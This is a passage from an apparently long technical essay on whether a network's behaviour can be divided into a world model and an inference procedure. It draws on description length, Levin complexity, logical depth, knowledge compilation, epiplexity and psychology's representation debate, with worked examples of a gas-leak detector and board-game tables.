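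They are more hopeful about looking inside the person's algorithm. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, because she wants the money. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half, because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Reading the program would tell us which Alice we have if its variables mean what their names suggest. That condition raises the same difficulty as the Bayes net whose nodes are called "rain" and "sprinkler".

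### The same argument for a model and a procedure

Most of this applies to networks with only the names changed. Let $(m, i)$ be any decomposition of a network that computes $f$.

1. A program that contains $m$ and $i$, plus an instruction to apply $i$ to $m$ and the input, computes $f$. So $K(f) \le K(m, i) + c_1$, and no pair can be much shorter than the function.
2. If $m$ is the shortest program for $f$ and $i$ only runs it, the length of the pair is at most $K(f) + c_2$.
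3. If $m$ is empty and $i$ is that same program, the length is at most $K(f) + c_3$.

Each constant is the length in bits of a short, fixed instruction. So no decomposition can be shorter than the extreme pairs by more than $c_1 + c_2$ or $c_1 + c_3$ bits. If there are finitely many inputs and they are easy to list, a full table of answers also comes close to the minimum length, because a loop can generate it.

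The reversed pair also has a counterpart in the detector. We can swap each sensor's two probabilities in the generative model, replace the prior probability of a leak with that of no leak, and have the inference procedure subtract its result from 1. The detector's answers don't change, and as long as the two parts stay together, the only difference is that "leak" means "no leak" inside the model. But if an engineer removed the model and gave it to ordinary inference software, the software would report a leak whenever the building was safe. Rewards raise the same problem, since people usually want to extract a reward to give it to a better planner.

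The conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the minimum doesn't automatically carry over. If $f$ plays Go perfectly, a short program for it states the rules and searches every possible continuation, and quite possibly no shorter program exists. In that case the shortest program for $f$ is already a compact model with a procedure that does a lot of computation. The extreme pair in step 2 is short only because its $m$ contains that entire program. The worked-out-answer decomposition then ties with the extreme pairs, so it does better than in the human case.

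Real Go networks make mistakes, however, and a decomposition has to reproduce them all, so the rules plus a perfect search would give the wrong function. Keeping the rules as the model would require describing a procedure that makes the same mistakes as the network, and that might take more bits than listing the network's weights. The network's errors correspond to the human biases in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, so their conjecture is plausible for many trained networks, though nobody has a general proof.

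A related theory does manage to divide information into two parts without collapsing into an extreme. Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, writes the complexity of a string as the shortest two-part code for it:

$$K(x) = \min_T \{K(T) + K(x \mid T)\} \quad \text{up to a constant.}$$

The program $T$ captures the regularities, and the remainder captures what is accidental. For observations of the planets, $T$ would contain the laws of gravity and the remainder the measurement errors. He shows that this division becomes trivial if $T$ can be any program, because one can then choose a universal interpreter, which has a small fixed length, and move all the information into the remainder. He therefore allows only programs that return an answer for every input. With that restriction, three quite different classes of model assign the same amount of meaningful information to a string, up to a logarithmic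 term.

The remedy doesn't seem to help with networks. It would exclude an interpreter for arbitrary programs, but an interpreter that runs any ordinary layered network from its weights always finishes, so the stored-answer extreme is still allowed. The empty model is also still allowed, because the network itself always returns an answer. Vitányi's theory separates regularity from noise, but the model and the inference procedure both belong to the regularity, and the theory gives no reason to separate them.

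### Which language to count in

Description length depends on the language, but in a limited way. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $b$ such that

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le b \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest program for a string $x$ by at most a constant, because a program in one language also runs in the other once we add a translator, whose length doesn't depend on $x$. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies this to LISP and Python and concludes that the constant may be large but doesn't matter for long enough strings. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* goes further and calls complexity an intrinsic attribute of the object.

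That is fair for the total length $K(f)$ when $f$ is complicated. It doesn't settle how to divide $f$ into two parts, because the lengths of competing decompositions may differ by no more than a constant. In ordinary statistics, more data solve this problem. If a coin is biased, each new toss tends to widen the gap in length between the "fair" and "biased" descriptions, until the gap exceeds the length of any translator. Exact decompositions of the same network all reproduce every answer, so more answers can't widen the gap between them.

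In the detector example, changing a single command in the language can change which description is shorter. Suppose a language has a one-character command for applying Bayes' rule to a list of probabilities. The generative description takes 168 + 8 = 176 bits. The weighted sum takes 88 bits for its numbers and 104 for the 13 characters of `1/(1+exp(-s))`, which makes 192 bits before counting the code for the sum. In a language with a one-character command for logistic regression instead, the weighted sum takes 96 bits and is much shorter than the generative description. Both languages seem reasonable, since statisticians use both commands all the time. A common way to turn length into probability gives a description of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so the 16-bit lead in the first language would count as odds of about 65,000 to 1, due entirely to the choice of commands.

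Grünwald answers the charge that description length is arbitrary with a refined version of the principle, which fixes the code and measures the complexity of a whole family of hypotheses by how many distinguishable patterns of data the family can fit. This is better than counting parameters. He cites an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on Stevens' and Fechner's laws, which both relate physical intensity to sensation and have two parameters each. When the experimenters generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law still fitted better in 67% of the trials because it is more flexible.

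The refined principle removes the arbitrariness, but it can't measure the distinction we wanted between the detector's two compact descriptions. If we judge a naive Bayes model only by its answers about leaks, it covers the same family of answers as logistic regression, so the two receive exactly the same complexity.

### Laws of physics and initial conditions

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their argument would undermine physics too. Let $E$ be everything that ever happens, $C$ the initial conditions and $L$ the laws, so that $L(C) = E$. A "law" that ignores the initial conditions and produces $E$ also fits. So does an "initial condition" that lists all of $E$, paired with a law that reads out the list. By the same steps, both pairs are within a constant of the shortest in length. On this view, the argument must prove too much, because most people still think physicists are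 right to look for simple laws.

The reply is correct that the odd pairs exist in physics, and it makes a good point about why they are short. If the shortest way to produce $E$ is to run the true laws from the true starting point, then a "law" that ignores $C$ must encode both $L$ and $C$, plus an extra instruction. As in the Go example, a search for the shortest pair would then find the true one first. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need their conjecture as well as their theorems.

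Physicists drop a ball from many heights, so their case for a single law depends on more than one extra instruction. Each drop is a new initial condition under the same law. Writing a separate "law" for each drop adds extra instructions every time, so the gap in description length grows with the evidence and soon exceeds the length of any translator.

The analogy with networks fails here. When a network answers many questions, the input varies, as the height of the ball does, while the whole function $f$ stays fixed. The law of falling bodies therefore corresponds to $f$, not to the model inside it. Simplicity is a good guide for guessing the rest of a network's answers after seeing some of them. It doesn't follow that simplicity can divide $f$ into a model and an inference procedure, because both stay fixed while the inputs vary. To separate them by the physicist's method, we would need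 cases in which one changes and the other doesn't.

### One model for many questions

The best argument for simplicity comes from cases where several tasks depend on the same facts. A description can then state the facts once and add a short procedure for each task, whereas a description without a shared model has to repeat them for each task. This was one of Guiver's reasons for the design of Infer.NET. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise note that a reward function is usually a shorter and more robust way to represent a task than a policy.

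Suppose that some of the detector's sensors may have failed, and that the detector knows which ones but must still report the probability of a leak. Each sensor now has three states (firing, silent or missing), so a full table needs $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ answers, or 472,392 bits. Writing a separate weighted sum for each of the 1,024 possible sets of working sensors takes 6,144 numbers, or 49,152 bits. The generative model still takes 168 bits, and its procedure only needs to skip the missing sensors.

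A defender of the weighted sum can do better than 6,144 numbers by storing the prior log-odds and two further numbers for each sensor:

$$a_j = \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}, \qquad b_j = \log\frac{1-p_j}{1-q_j}.$$

The procedure adds $a_j$ if the sensor fires, $b_j$ if it is silent and nothing if it is missing. It also takes 21 numbers. But if the sensor carries some information about leaks, $a_j$ and $b_j$ determine $p_j$ and $q_j$ exactly, so the defender has matched the generative model's length only by writing the same model with different parameters. Settings A and B also no longer both fit, because they differ on what a single silent sensor implies about a leak when the other nine are missing.

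Simplicity explains only part of the result. The new answers about missing sensors would have ruled out one of the two settings even without counting bits. Counting bits explains why nobody should write 1,024 separate sums. The extreme pairs also become possible again if we treat the whole collection of tasks as a single function, because we can then put its entire program into $m$ or into $i$.

The argument becomes stronger if the procedure is shared as well. Ten buildings, each with its own leak and sensor probabilities, and ten kinds of question about each building give 100 functions, but ten models and ten procedures are enough to describe them all. We can then tell the two apart without relying on labels, because the model changes only with the building and the inference procedure changes only with the question. If we require each part to be written separately, the extreme pairs have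 long descriptions, since every "model" that contains a complete program has to repeat all ten procedures. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't impose this requirement, because a single program can store the repeated code once and copy it where needed. The argument therefore needs the requirement as an added stipulation, though a reasonable one.

The shortest description of a network's answers also need not match what the network contains. A network that answers ten kinds of question could hold ten separate copies of the facts and give the same answers as a network with one shared copy. The shortest description of those answers would be the same for both.

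### What short descriptions are good for

Simplicity might still be worth pursuing as a guide to other qualities. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) review when this works in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* They distinguish parsimony by constraints (the model can fit fewer possible patterns of data) from parsimony by components (the model has fewer meaningful parts). Short description length is one way to achieve parsimony by constraints. A theory can have one kind without the other, as quantum electrodynamics does with its many components and extremely precise predictions.

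A model with fewer components is often easier to understand, but not always. Dubova and colleagues mention nonlinear models with a single parameter that can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, which makes the parameter very hard to interpret. The detector's weighted sum is a milder case. It has fewer numbers than the generative model, but each weight mixes a sensor's behaviour during a leak with its behaviour at other times. An engineer could check each of the generative model's sensor probabilities by testing a sensor, so the longer description is better for this purpose.

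Simplifying assumptions improve prediction when they are right and harm it when they are wrong. Extra parameters don't always harm prediction. Dubova and colleagues adapt an earlier illustration in which polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both achieve low prediction error on data from a third-degree curve. They leave open how well such oversized models predict in entirely new settings. Good predictions on familiar kinds of data are therefore weak evidence that a network contains a compact model.

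Their examples of efficiency bear most directly on the choice between stored and worked-out answers. Scientists sometimes have a compact model that takes too long to use, so they train a large neural network to imitate its results. Sukys and colleagues did this for the Chemical Master Equation, which otherwise requires computationally intensive simulation or approximation. The network takes more bits to describe and a lot of computation to train, but people choose this approach, called amortised inference, because it answers quickly. An ordinary layered network also has to answer in a fixed number of steps, and the shortest program for its answers might need far more.

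## Charging for computation as well as length

Description length does not depend on running time, so an exhaustive search counts as a short description of perfect Go even though no computer could finish the search. Penalising running time as well doesn't remove the extreme pairs, but it could determine whether a table of answers or a long calculation scores better.

### A price for time

Levin's complexity, written $Kt$, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) defines it in this form:

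$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil\},$$

where the program $p$ is $|p|$ bits long and prints the string $x$ in $t$ steps. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. A program that contains all of $x$ and copies it out shows that $Kt(x)$ is at most $|x| + \log_2 |x|$ plus a constant. Such a program is the stored-answer extreme, and it pays for its full length but almost nothing for its time.

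One can also limit running time instead of penalizing it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines both Levin's measure and $K^t$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Levin's measure has no such cutoff, so a slow program can still score best if it is short enough.

Suppose a board game has 1,024 starting positions, and a device reports whether the first player can force a win from a given one. A table needs 1,024 bits for the answers and, say, 76 for the lookup code, and it answers in 16 steps. A program that contains the rules and a search needs 300 bits but takes $2^{34}$ steps, or about 17 seconds at a billion steps a second. If we add $\lambda$ bits for each doubling of time, the total is $1{,}100 + 4\lambda$ bits for the table and $300 + 34\lambda$ bits for the search.

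| Bits charged per doubling of time | Table | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (length only) | 1,100 | 300 |
| 1 (Levin's rate) | 1,104 | 334 |
| 26.7 | 1,207 | 1,207 |
| 40 | 1,260 | 1,660 |

Counting both length and computation, the table has a lower total than the search when the charge exceeds 26.7 bits per doubling of the number of steps. At Levin's rate, the search's total is still 770 bits lower, so his charge hardly affects the result. If we charged for each step instead of each doubling, the table would have the lower total at any rate above one bit per 21 million steps.

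The comparison also depends on whether we count setup time. Another device could work out all 1,024 answers when first switched on, store them, and look them up from then on. Its description takes about 400 bits, for the search program, the lookup code and a short loop. If we count only the time per answer, this device beats the printed table at every value of $\lambda$, and it beats the search once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.3. But the setup takes $2^{44}$ steps, or nearly five hours. If we count those steps as well, the device saves time over the search only after about 1,024 questions. It also needs as much memory as the printed table, and neither length nor time accounts for memory.

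Levin's measure is computable, which gives it a practical advantage over Kolmogorov complexity. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) describes a search that computes it by running many short programs in parallel, one step at a time, and adding longer ones until a program prints the string.

If we turn Levin's bits into weights in the usual way, a program gets weight $2^{-|p|}/t$, so one that takes twice as long gets half the weight. A speed prior is a probability distribution with this kind of preference for fast programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that a variant of it can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size). Computing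 the variant takes doubly exponential time.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* proves that if a fast program prints an infinite sequence, then under the speed prior a long enough beginning of that sequence is very unlikely to have come from a much slower program. The theorem assumes the speed prior, so it can't be evidence for that prior. It also can't identify the program behind a device with 1,024 possible inputs, because "much slower" means that the running time grows at a faster rate as the sequence gets longer, and such a device has no growth rate to compare.

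### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth keeps length and time separate. As *Measuring complexity* (2019) defines it, the depth of a string at significance level $s$ is

$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\,T(p) : p \text{ prints } x \text{ and } |p| \le K(x) + s\,\},$$

where $T(p)$ is the running time of $p$. In words, it is the least time in which any nearly shortest program can print $x$.

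A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program copies it out. In an abstract reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bennett gives the digits of $\pi$ and the human body as examples of deep objects. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives an example from a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by a simple rule about their neighbours. The rule and the starting row take almost no bits to state, but recording one cell for $N$ steps takes a number of operations proportional to $N^2$, or roughly a million cell updates for 1,000 steps.

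Depth measures the computation needed to produce an object from a short description of it. If a network quickly produces a deep list of answers, any complete description of the network that runs equally fast must be more than $s$ bits longer than the shortest description of the list. Those extra bits must be somewhere in the network, but depth doesn't distinguish between stored answers and shortcuts.

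Bennett also proved that no deterministic process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones. So if the answers are deep and the network is fast, a long computation took place earlier, either in training or in making the training data. This holds whether the network stores answers or shortcuts.

Depth still depends on the significance level we choose, which is how many bits longer than the shortest program we allow a program to be. For the board game, a program of about 324 bits prints all 1,024 answers after $2^{44}$ steps, and a program of roughly 1,040 bits copies them out in about a thousand. Suppose there are no programs in between. If we allow fewer than about 700 extra bits, the list has a depth of 17.6 trillion steps, and if we allow more, it has a depth of about a thousand. Depth also depends on the computer. According to *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity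 Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015), switching to a different universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most an added constant, but can multiply depth by a constant factor.

### Rewriting a theory in advance

The device that fills in its own table when switched on is a small example of knowledge compilation. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) describes the general method, which is to translate a logical theory once, offline, into a form that makes later questions easy to answer. The computation used for translation is then spread over all those questions. In a decomposition into model and inference procedure, compilation takes work out of the procedure and stores the results in the model.

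A theory usually starts as a list of conditions such as "A or not B", all of which must hold. Logicians call this conjunctive normal form, or CNF. To find out whether the theory implies "A or C", we can set A and C to false and check whether any setting of the other variables satisfies every condition. If none does, the theory implies "A or C". This can take a long search, because a setting that satisfies one condition may break another.

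One compiled form, decomposable negation normal form (DNNF), avoids the search. It is a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which the parts below an "and" gate never share variables, so they can't conflict. An "and" gate is therefore satisfiable if all of its parts are, while an "or" gate needs only one satisfiable part. A single pass from bottom to top determines whether the whole circuit is satisfiable. If the parts of every "or" gate also exclude each other, the same kind of pass can count the satisfying settings by adding at "or" gates and multiplying at "and" gates.

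Darwiche and Marquis order these forms by how compact they are. DNNF is among the most compact, ordered decision diagrams take more space, and a plain list of every satisfying setting takes the most. The plain list is nearly a lookup table, and it makes the widest range of questions easy to answer.

The order in which a decision diagram reads its inputs can have a huge effect on its size. For a theory that says 20 pairs of switches match, a diagram that reads each pair together needs about 60 nodes. One that reads all the left-hand switches first needs more than a million, because it has to keep track of every combination of them. Compiling a theory into a decision diagram can also save space. The rule "an odd number of these switches are on" has a small diagram but needs an exponentially long list of conditions.

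Some of the worst-case size gaps are theorems, while others depend on unproved assumptions.

| Translation from a list of conditions into | Worst-case growth in size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An ordered decision diagram | Exponential | Proved |
| A DNNF circuit | Exponential | Conditional in 2002, proved in 2014 |
| Any form that answers implication questions in polynomial time | More than polynomial | Conditional |

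*A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2014) removes the need for the assumption in the second row. It uses theories with one variable for each point of a sparse but well-connected graph and one condition, "x or y", for each line between two points. Every satisfying setting must pass through one of a certain group of gates in the circuit, and each of these gates can handle only a tiny fraction of the settings, so the number of gates must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

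This theorem is less relevant to networks than it looks. Implication questions about these theories are easy to answer without compiling anything. If someone sets a few variables to false, we can set all the others to true and check whether any condition has both of its variables false. The theorem shows that one kind of circuit is a bad way to store these theories, but a network doesn't have to use that kind of circuit.

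The last row of the table does apply to networks, because it covers every possible data structure. It assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means that some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved by any family of circuits whose size grows only polynomially with the input. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, then for some theories no network of polynomial size can answer every implication question in one pass, whether we describe the network as looking answers up or as working them out. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) shows a more recent gap that is also conditional. If a related assumption about complexity classes holds, one compiled language can't always match the compactness of another.

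These results concern growth, but a single network has a fixed size, so counting its bits is more informative. A trillion 16-bit weights hold $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which is enough for a plain table of yes-or-no answers for every combination of 43 yes-or-no inputs, but not of 44. This rules out a plain table for any larger input, without any assumption about complexity classes. It doesn't rule out a compressed table, and a compiled circuit is a very good one when the theory is simple enough. *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016) cites a result that when a theory's conditions connect in a nearly tree-like pattern, its DNNF circuit grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, multiplied by a factor that depends exponentially on how far the pattern is from a tree.

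In practice, the choice between compiling a problem and searching afresh often depends on how much time and memory compiling takes. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) splits compilation across several machines because large problems often need more memory or time than one machine has. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that solvers that search afresh can be faster than methods that compile.

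### When shorter codes remove inference

*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) uses a coding argument to explain why some variational autoencoders learn encoders that ignore their input.

We could send an image $x$ to someone who has the same autoencoder by sending the hidden numbers $z$ first and then whatever else is needed to recover $x$. This wastes bits, because many values of $z$ would work. Bits-back coding recovers the wasted bits by using a second message to choose $z$ from the encoder's distribution over plausible values. After decoding the image, the receiver runs the same encoder on it and recovers the second message from the choice of $z$. After subtracting the second message's bits, the expected message length for an image is the training bound $\mathcal{L}(x)$ with its sign reversed, which is $-\log p(x)$ plus the mismatch between the encoder's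 distribution and the exact posterior. Imperfect inference therefore makes the message longer by exactly that mismatch. The gap of 2.77 nats that Cremer and colleagues measured on handwritten digits adds about 4 bits per image, and the gap of 52.22 nats they measured on simplified photographs adds about 75.

Now suppose the decoder is autoregressive, so it predicts each pixel from the previous ones. With enough capacity, such a decoder can fit the images without using $z$ at all. An image then carries no information about $z$, so the exact posterior is the same as the prior. The encoder can match it perfectly by returning the prior for every image, which removes the extra code length caused by imperfect inference. Using $z$ would bring that extra length back with no benefit.

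Other researchers had seen hidden variables go unused and attributed this to difficulties early in training. Chen and colleagues argue that the variables would go unused even if training found the best possible solution. Correctly minimizing code length therefore selects a rich decoder and an inference procedure that ignores its input.

The penalty here is for inaccuracy, not time, although the two are connected. If exact inference required no computation, the code that uses $z$ and the code that ignores it could be equally short. The code length also leaves out the decoder's weights, which sender and receiver already share, so a strong decoder is not penalised for its size. A full two-part code that included the weights could give a different result.

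Chen and colleagues suggest using this effect deliberately, by giving the decoder only a small window of pixels around the one it is drawing. The decoder can then handle texture by itself, but information about overall shape has to go through $z$. The designer chooses the size of the window, which determines how much inference the encoder must do.

### What a bounded observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put a limit on time instead of a price. They consider programs that assign probabilities to data $X$ and finish within $T$ steps. From these they choose the program $P^*$ that minimises the two-part length

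$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The epiplexity of the data is $|P^*|$, the length of the chosen program. It measures how much structure an observer with this much time can extract. The second term, calculated for $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from Levin's measure. It stretches a short random seed, say 128 bits, into a million bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Levin's measure is small for this output because a short, fast program containing the seed can print it. But an observer without the seed can't find the pattern. Finzi and colleagues prove that the entropy for such an observer is close to the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant, so the output has a lot of apparent randomness to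 them and almost no structure to learn.

An observer with little time can also need a longer program than the one that produced the data. One reason is that predicting often requires working backwards. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this with sequences of eight symbols in which a table gave the probabilities of the next symbol. They showed a network only part of the table. The program that generated the sequences didn't have to estimate anything, but to predict well, the network had to use the visible entries and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. Measured epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

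The other reason is that an observer may not have time to run the true rules. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid follow a few simple rules, and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. An observer who doesn't have time to apply the rules step by step can instead learn the kinds of pattern, their speeds and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program but less computation. This would also explain how AlphaZero, which starts from the short rules of a game and a short learning algorithm, ends up with megabytes of useful information in its weights.

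Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict a later state of a cellular automaton called rule 54 directly, and others to write out the intermediate states first. At small compute budgets, the direct networks gave shorter total descriptions, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a threshold, the networks that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and both the total length and the epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. They expect such a fall to be uncommon, and think more compute will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

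This repeats the board-game comparison with real networks, and the better description again depends on the budget. But it compares different networks, each trained to answer in its own way. An engineer can use it to predict which kind of network to expect at a given budget, but not to decide how to divide an existing network into a model and an inference procedure.

Epiplexity also doesn't separate a model from an inference procedure. Finzi and colleagues use "model" to mean the whole predicting program, including any inference it does. In their autoencoder example, one needs the encoder to estimate how probable an image is but not to generate images, so the extra length comes from an inference procedure. The gliders are closer to extra facts about the world, though one could equally call them shortcuts in a procedure that applies the original rules.

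The proven results are also weaker than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues think the length of the program that generates data probably sets no general limit on the data's epiplexity, but they haven't proved this. They prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is a very slow rate. Their measurements also depend on the method, since the quicker of their two estimates is typically several times larger than the more rigorous one.

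### Who sets the exchange rate

Levin's rate of one bit per doubling of runtime is justified for a blind search over programs. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates and therefore the search time. Doubling the time each candidate runs also doubles the search time. This justification doesn't apply to ordinary training, which adjusts weights gradually instead of trying every program, or to describing a finished network, which requires no search.

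Theory doesn't single out one way of weighting computation against length for all purposes. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) places Kolmogorov's and Levin's measures on a continuum of ways to combine length with the logarithm of time. Quantities that behave like temperature and pressure determine the position on this continuum, and the same mathematics can include a penalty for memory.

Hardware seems a more promising basis for weighing time against storage, because an engineer can work out how much money or energy a gigabyte of memory and a billion operations require. But the weighting also depends on how many questions people will ask, which isn't a property of the network. On the same chip, searching takes fewer total steps than building a table if people will ask about the board game 100 times, and more if they will ask a million times.

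Whoever describes a network has to choose the rate, even if the training objective sets one. An autoencoder's objective adds one nat to the loss for each nat of mismatch between the encoder's output and the exact posterior. But another designer could weight the mismatch differently and, in principle, arrive at the same network, so the rate isn't a fact about the network.

If a network performs ten billion operations for each answer, it is not carrying out a search that takes 17 billion. We can establish this by counting operations, without deciding how much weight to give computation relative to length. The count rules out that particular search as an account of what the network does, but it does not rule out the table, the compiled circuit or any faster search that nobody has thought of yet.

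## Response times and the dispute over mental representation

Psychologists cannot count the operations in a person's head, but they can time the person's answers. In the 1970s they used response times in a dispute much like the one about networks. The counterpart of the model was the "representation", the form in which the mind holds information, such as a picture or a sentence. The counterpart of the inference procedure was the "process", which is what the mind does with that information.

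### Searching a short list in memory

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed students a series of one to six digits and, about two seconds later, a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. The eight students whose data he reports made errors on only 1.3% of trials, so the interesting measurement was their response time.

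The average response time rose nearly in a straight line with the number of digits in the series, and was about 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit. A second experiment, in which students kept the same set of digits in mind for 120 test trials, gave almost exactly the same slope. *Effect of a simple experimental control* (Corbin and Marquer, 2008) reports that in 1975 Sternberg put the range of slopes at 35 to 45 milliseconds per item.

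Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, which psychologists call serial search. The 38 milliseconds is the time for one comparison, and the 397 covers everything else, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever.

He also inferred that the search continues to the end of the series even after finding a match. With $n$ digits in memory, a search that stops at a match makes $(n+1)/2$ comparisons on average when the digit is there and $n$ when it isn't, so the slope for "yes" answers should be half the slope for "no" answers. For series of two to six digits, the two slopes were about equal. Over all lengths they differed by 9.6 milliseconds, mainly because "yes" answers to a single digit were unusually fast. Sternberg points out that searching to the end could be faster than stopping at a match, since checking for a match after each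 comparison could take longer than finishing the search.

The obvious rival is parallel search, in which all the comparisons start at once and the answer has to wait for the slowest. This also takes longer with more digits, because a larger group is more likely to include a slow comparison. But if the comparisons are independent, each extra digit should usually add less than the one before. For example, if comparison times follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the slowest of $n$ takes on average

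$$m\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right).$$

To match the observed rise of 190 milliseconds between one digit and six, $m$ must be about 131. The second digit then adds 65 milliseconds and the sixth adds only 22, whereas Sternberg's line rises by 38 milliseconds for each added digit. He found that the data departed significantly from such a curve. He also calculated the largest rise that any parallel search with independent comparison times could produce, and the observed rise was larger.

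### Parallel searches that look serial

Sternberg's calculation assumes that the comparisons don't slow each other down. In the early 1970s, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that without this assumption, a parallel search can produce the same times as a serial one.

Suppose three comparisons would take 30, 40 and 44 milliseconds if each had the mind's full capacity. A serial search finishes them after 30, 70 and 114 milliseconds. In a parallel search, all three start together and share the capacity equally, so each runs at a third of full speed. The shortest finishes after 90 milliseconds. The other two then have 10 and 14 milliseconds of work left and run at half speed, so the next finishes at 110. The last has 4 milliseconds of work left and runs at full speed, so it finishes at 114.

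Both searches take the same total time for any three amounts of work, because in each the mind works at full capacity until all the work is done. If the comparison times are exponentially distributed, the intermediate finishing times also have the same distributions. For example, if a comparison takes an average of 38 milliseconds at full capacity, both searches finish their first, second and third comparisons after an average of 38, 76 and 114 milliseconds.

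Sternberg's straight line is therefore good evidence against an instant lookup and against independent parallel comparisons, but it can't show that people make one comparison at a time.

Townsend and others later developed factorial designs that separate some of these rivals by making each comparison harder independently of the others. Suppose someone has to check two symbols on a screen, and the experimenter can dim either one. A comparison takes 40 milliseconds for a bright symbol and 80 for a dim one.

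| How the comparisons run | Both bright | One dim | Both dim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both must finish | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| Parallel and independent, both must finish | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Parallel and independent, the first to finish is enough | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Parallel with shared capacity, both must finish | 80 | 120 | 160 |

In the serial search, each dimming adds 40 milliseconds. In the second row only the first dimming causes a delay, and in the third row only the second does, so an experimenter can detect either kind of independent parallel search. But the shared-capacity search gives the same times as the serial search in every condition, and even the whole distribution of total times doesn't distinguish them. The design also assumes that dimming one symbol slows only one comparison.

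Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, a guide for students who repeat the experiment, reports that Sternberg reviewed the alternatives in 2016 and still thought serial search to the end of the list was the best explanation. Serial search may be the best explanation without being the only one that fits the data.

### Anderson's argument that behaviour can't decide

The larger dispute was about mental imagery. Some psychologists thought that people imagine a cup on a table using something like a picture. Others thought they use propositions, abstract statements such as "the cup is on the table" that aren't in any particular language. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone can't settle this, because experiments always test a representation together with a process.

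In his notation, $E$ encodes a stimulus $s$ as an internal state, $T$ transforms that state, and $D$ turns the result into a response, so the response is $D(T(E(s)))$. A rival theory uses a different representation with its own encoding $E^*$. Anderson's argument requires a function $f$ that meets three conditions:

- $f$ gives every state of the first representation its own counterpart in the second, so that no two states share one.
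- One can compute $f$ in both directions.
- $f$ matches the encodings, so that $E^*(s) = f(E(s))$ for every stimulus.

The rival theory can then use the processes

$$T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1},$$

where the rightmost function applies first. In words, $T^*$ translates a state back into the first representation, does what $T$ would have done, and translates the result into the second. The translations cancel:

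$$D^*(T^*(E^*(s))) = D(f^{-1}(f(T(f^{-1}(f(E(s))))))) = D(T(E(s))).$$

The mimic need not be as clumsy as the construction suggests. In the gas-leak detector, one device could hold the odds of a leak and multiply them by a ratio for each sensor, while another holds the logarithm of the odds. Under the construction, the second device would convert back to odds, multiply, and take the logarithm again. But it could get the same result by adding the logarithm of the ratio. Anderson stresses that his proof shows only that a mimic exists, and that simpler ones may be available.

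Matching response times requires an extra assumption, that each step of $T^*$ takes as long as the corresponding step of $T$. A step of $T^*$ may include two translations, so its operations may have to run faster. Anderson accepts that knowledge of the brain could rule this out, but says that psychologists didn't have enough of it.

He works through an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. A picture theory can represent the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turn the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. A propositional theory can list the letter's strokes with their lengths and angles, plus one number for the direction of its axis, and change that number in small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to respond when the letter is tilted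 further.

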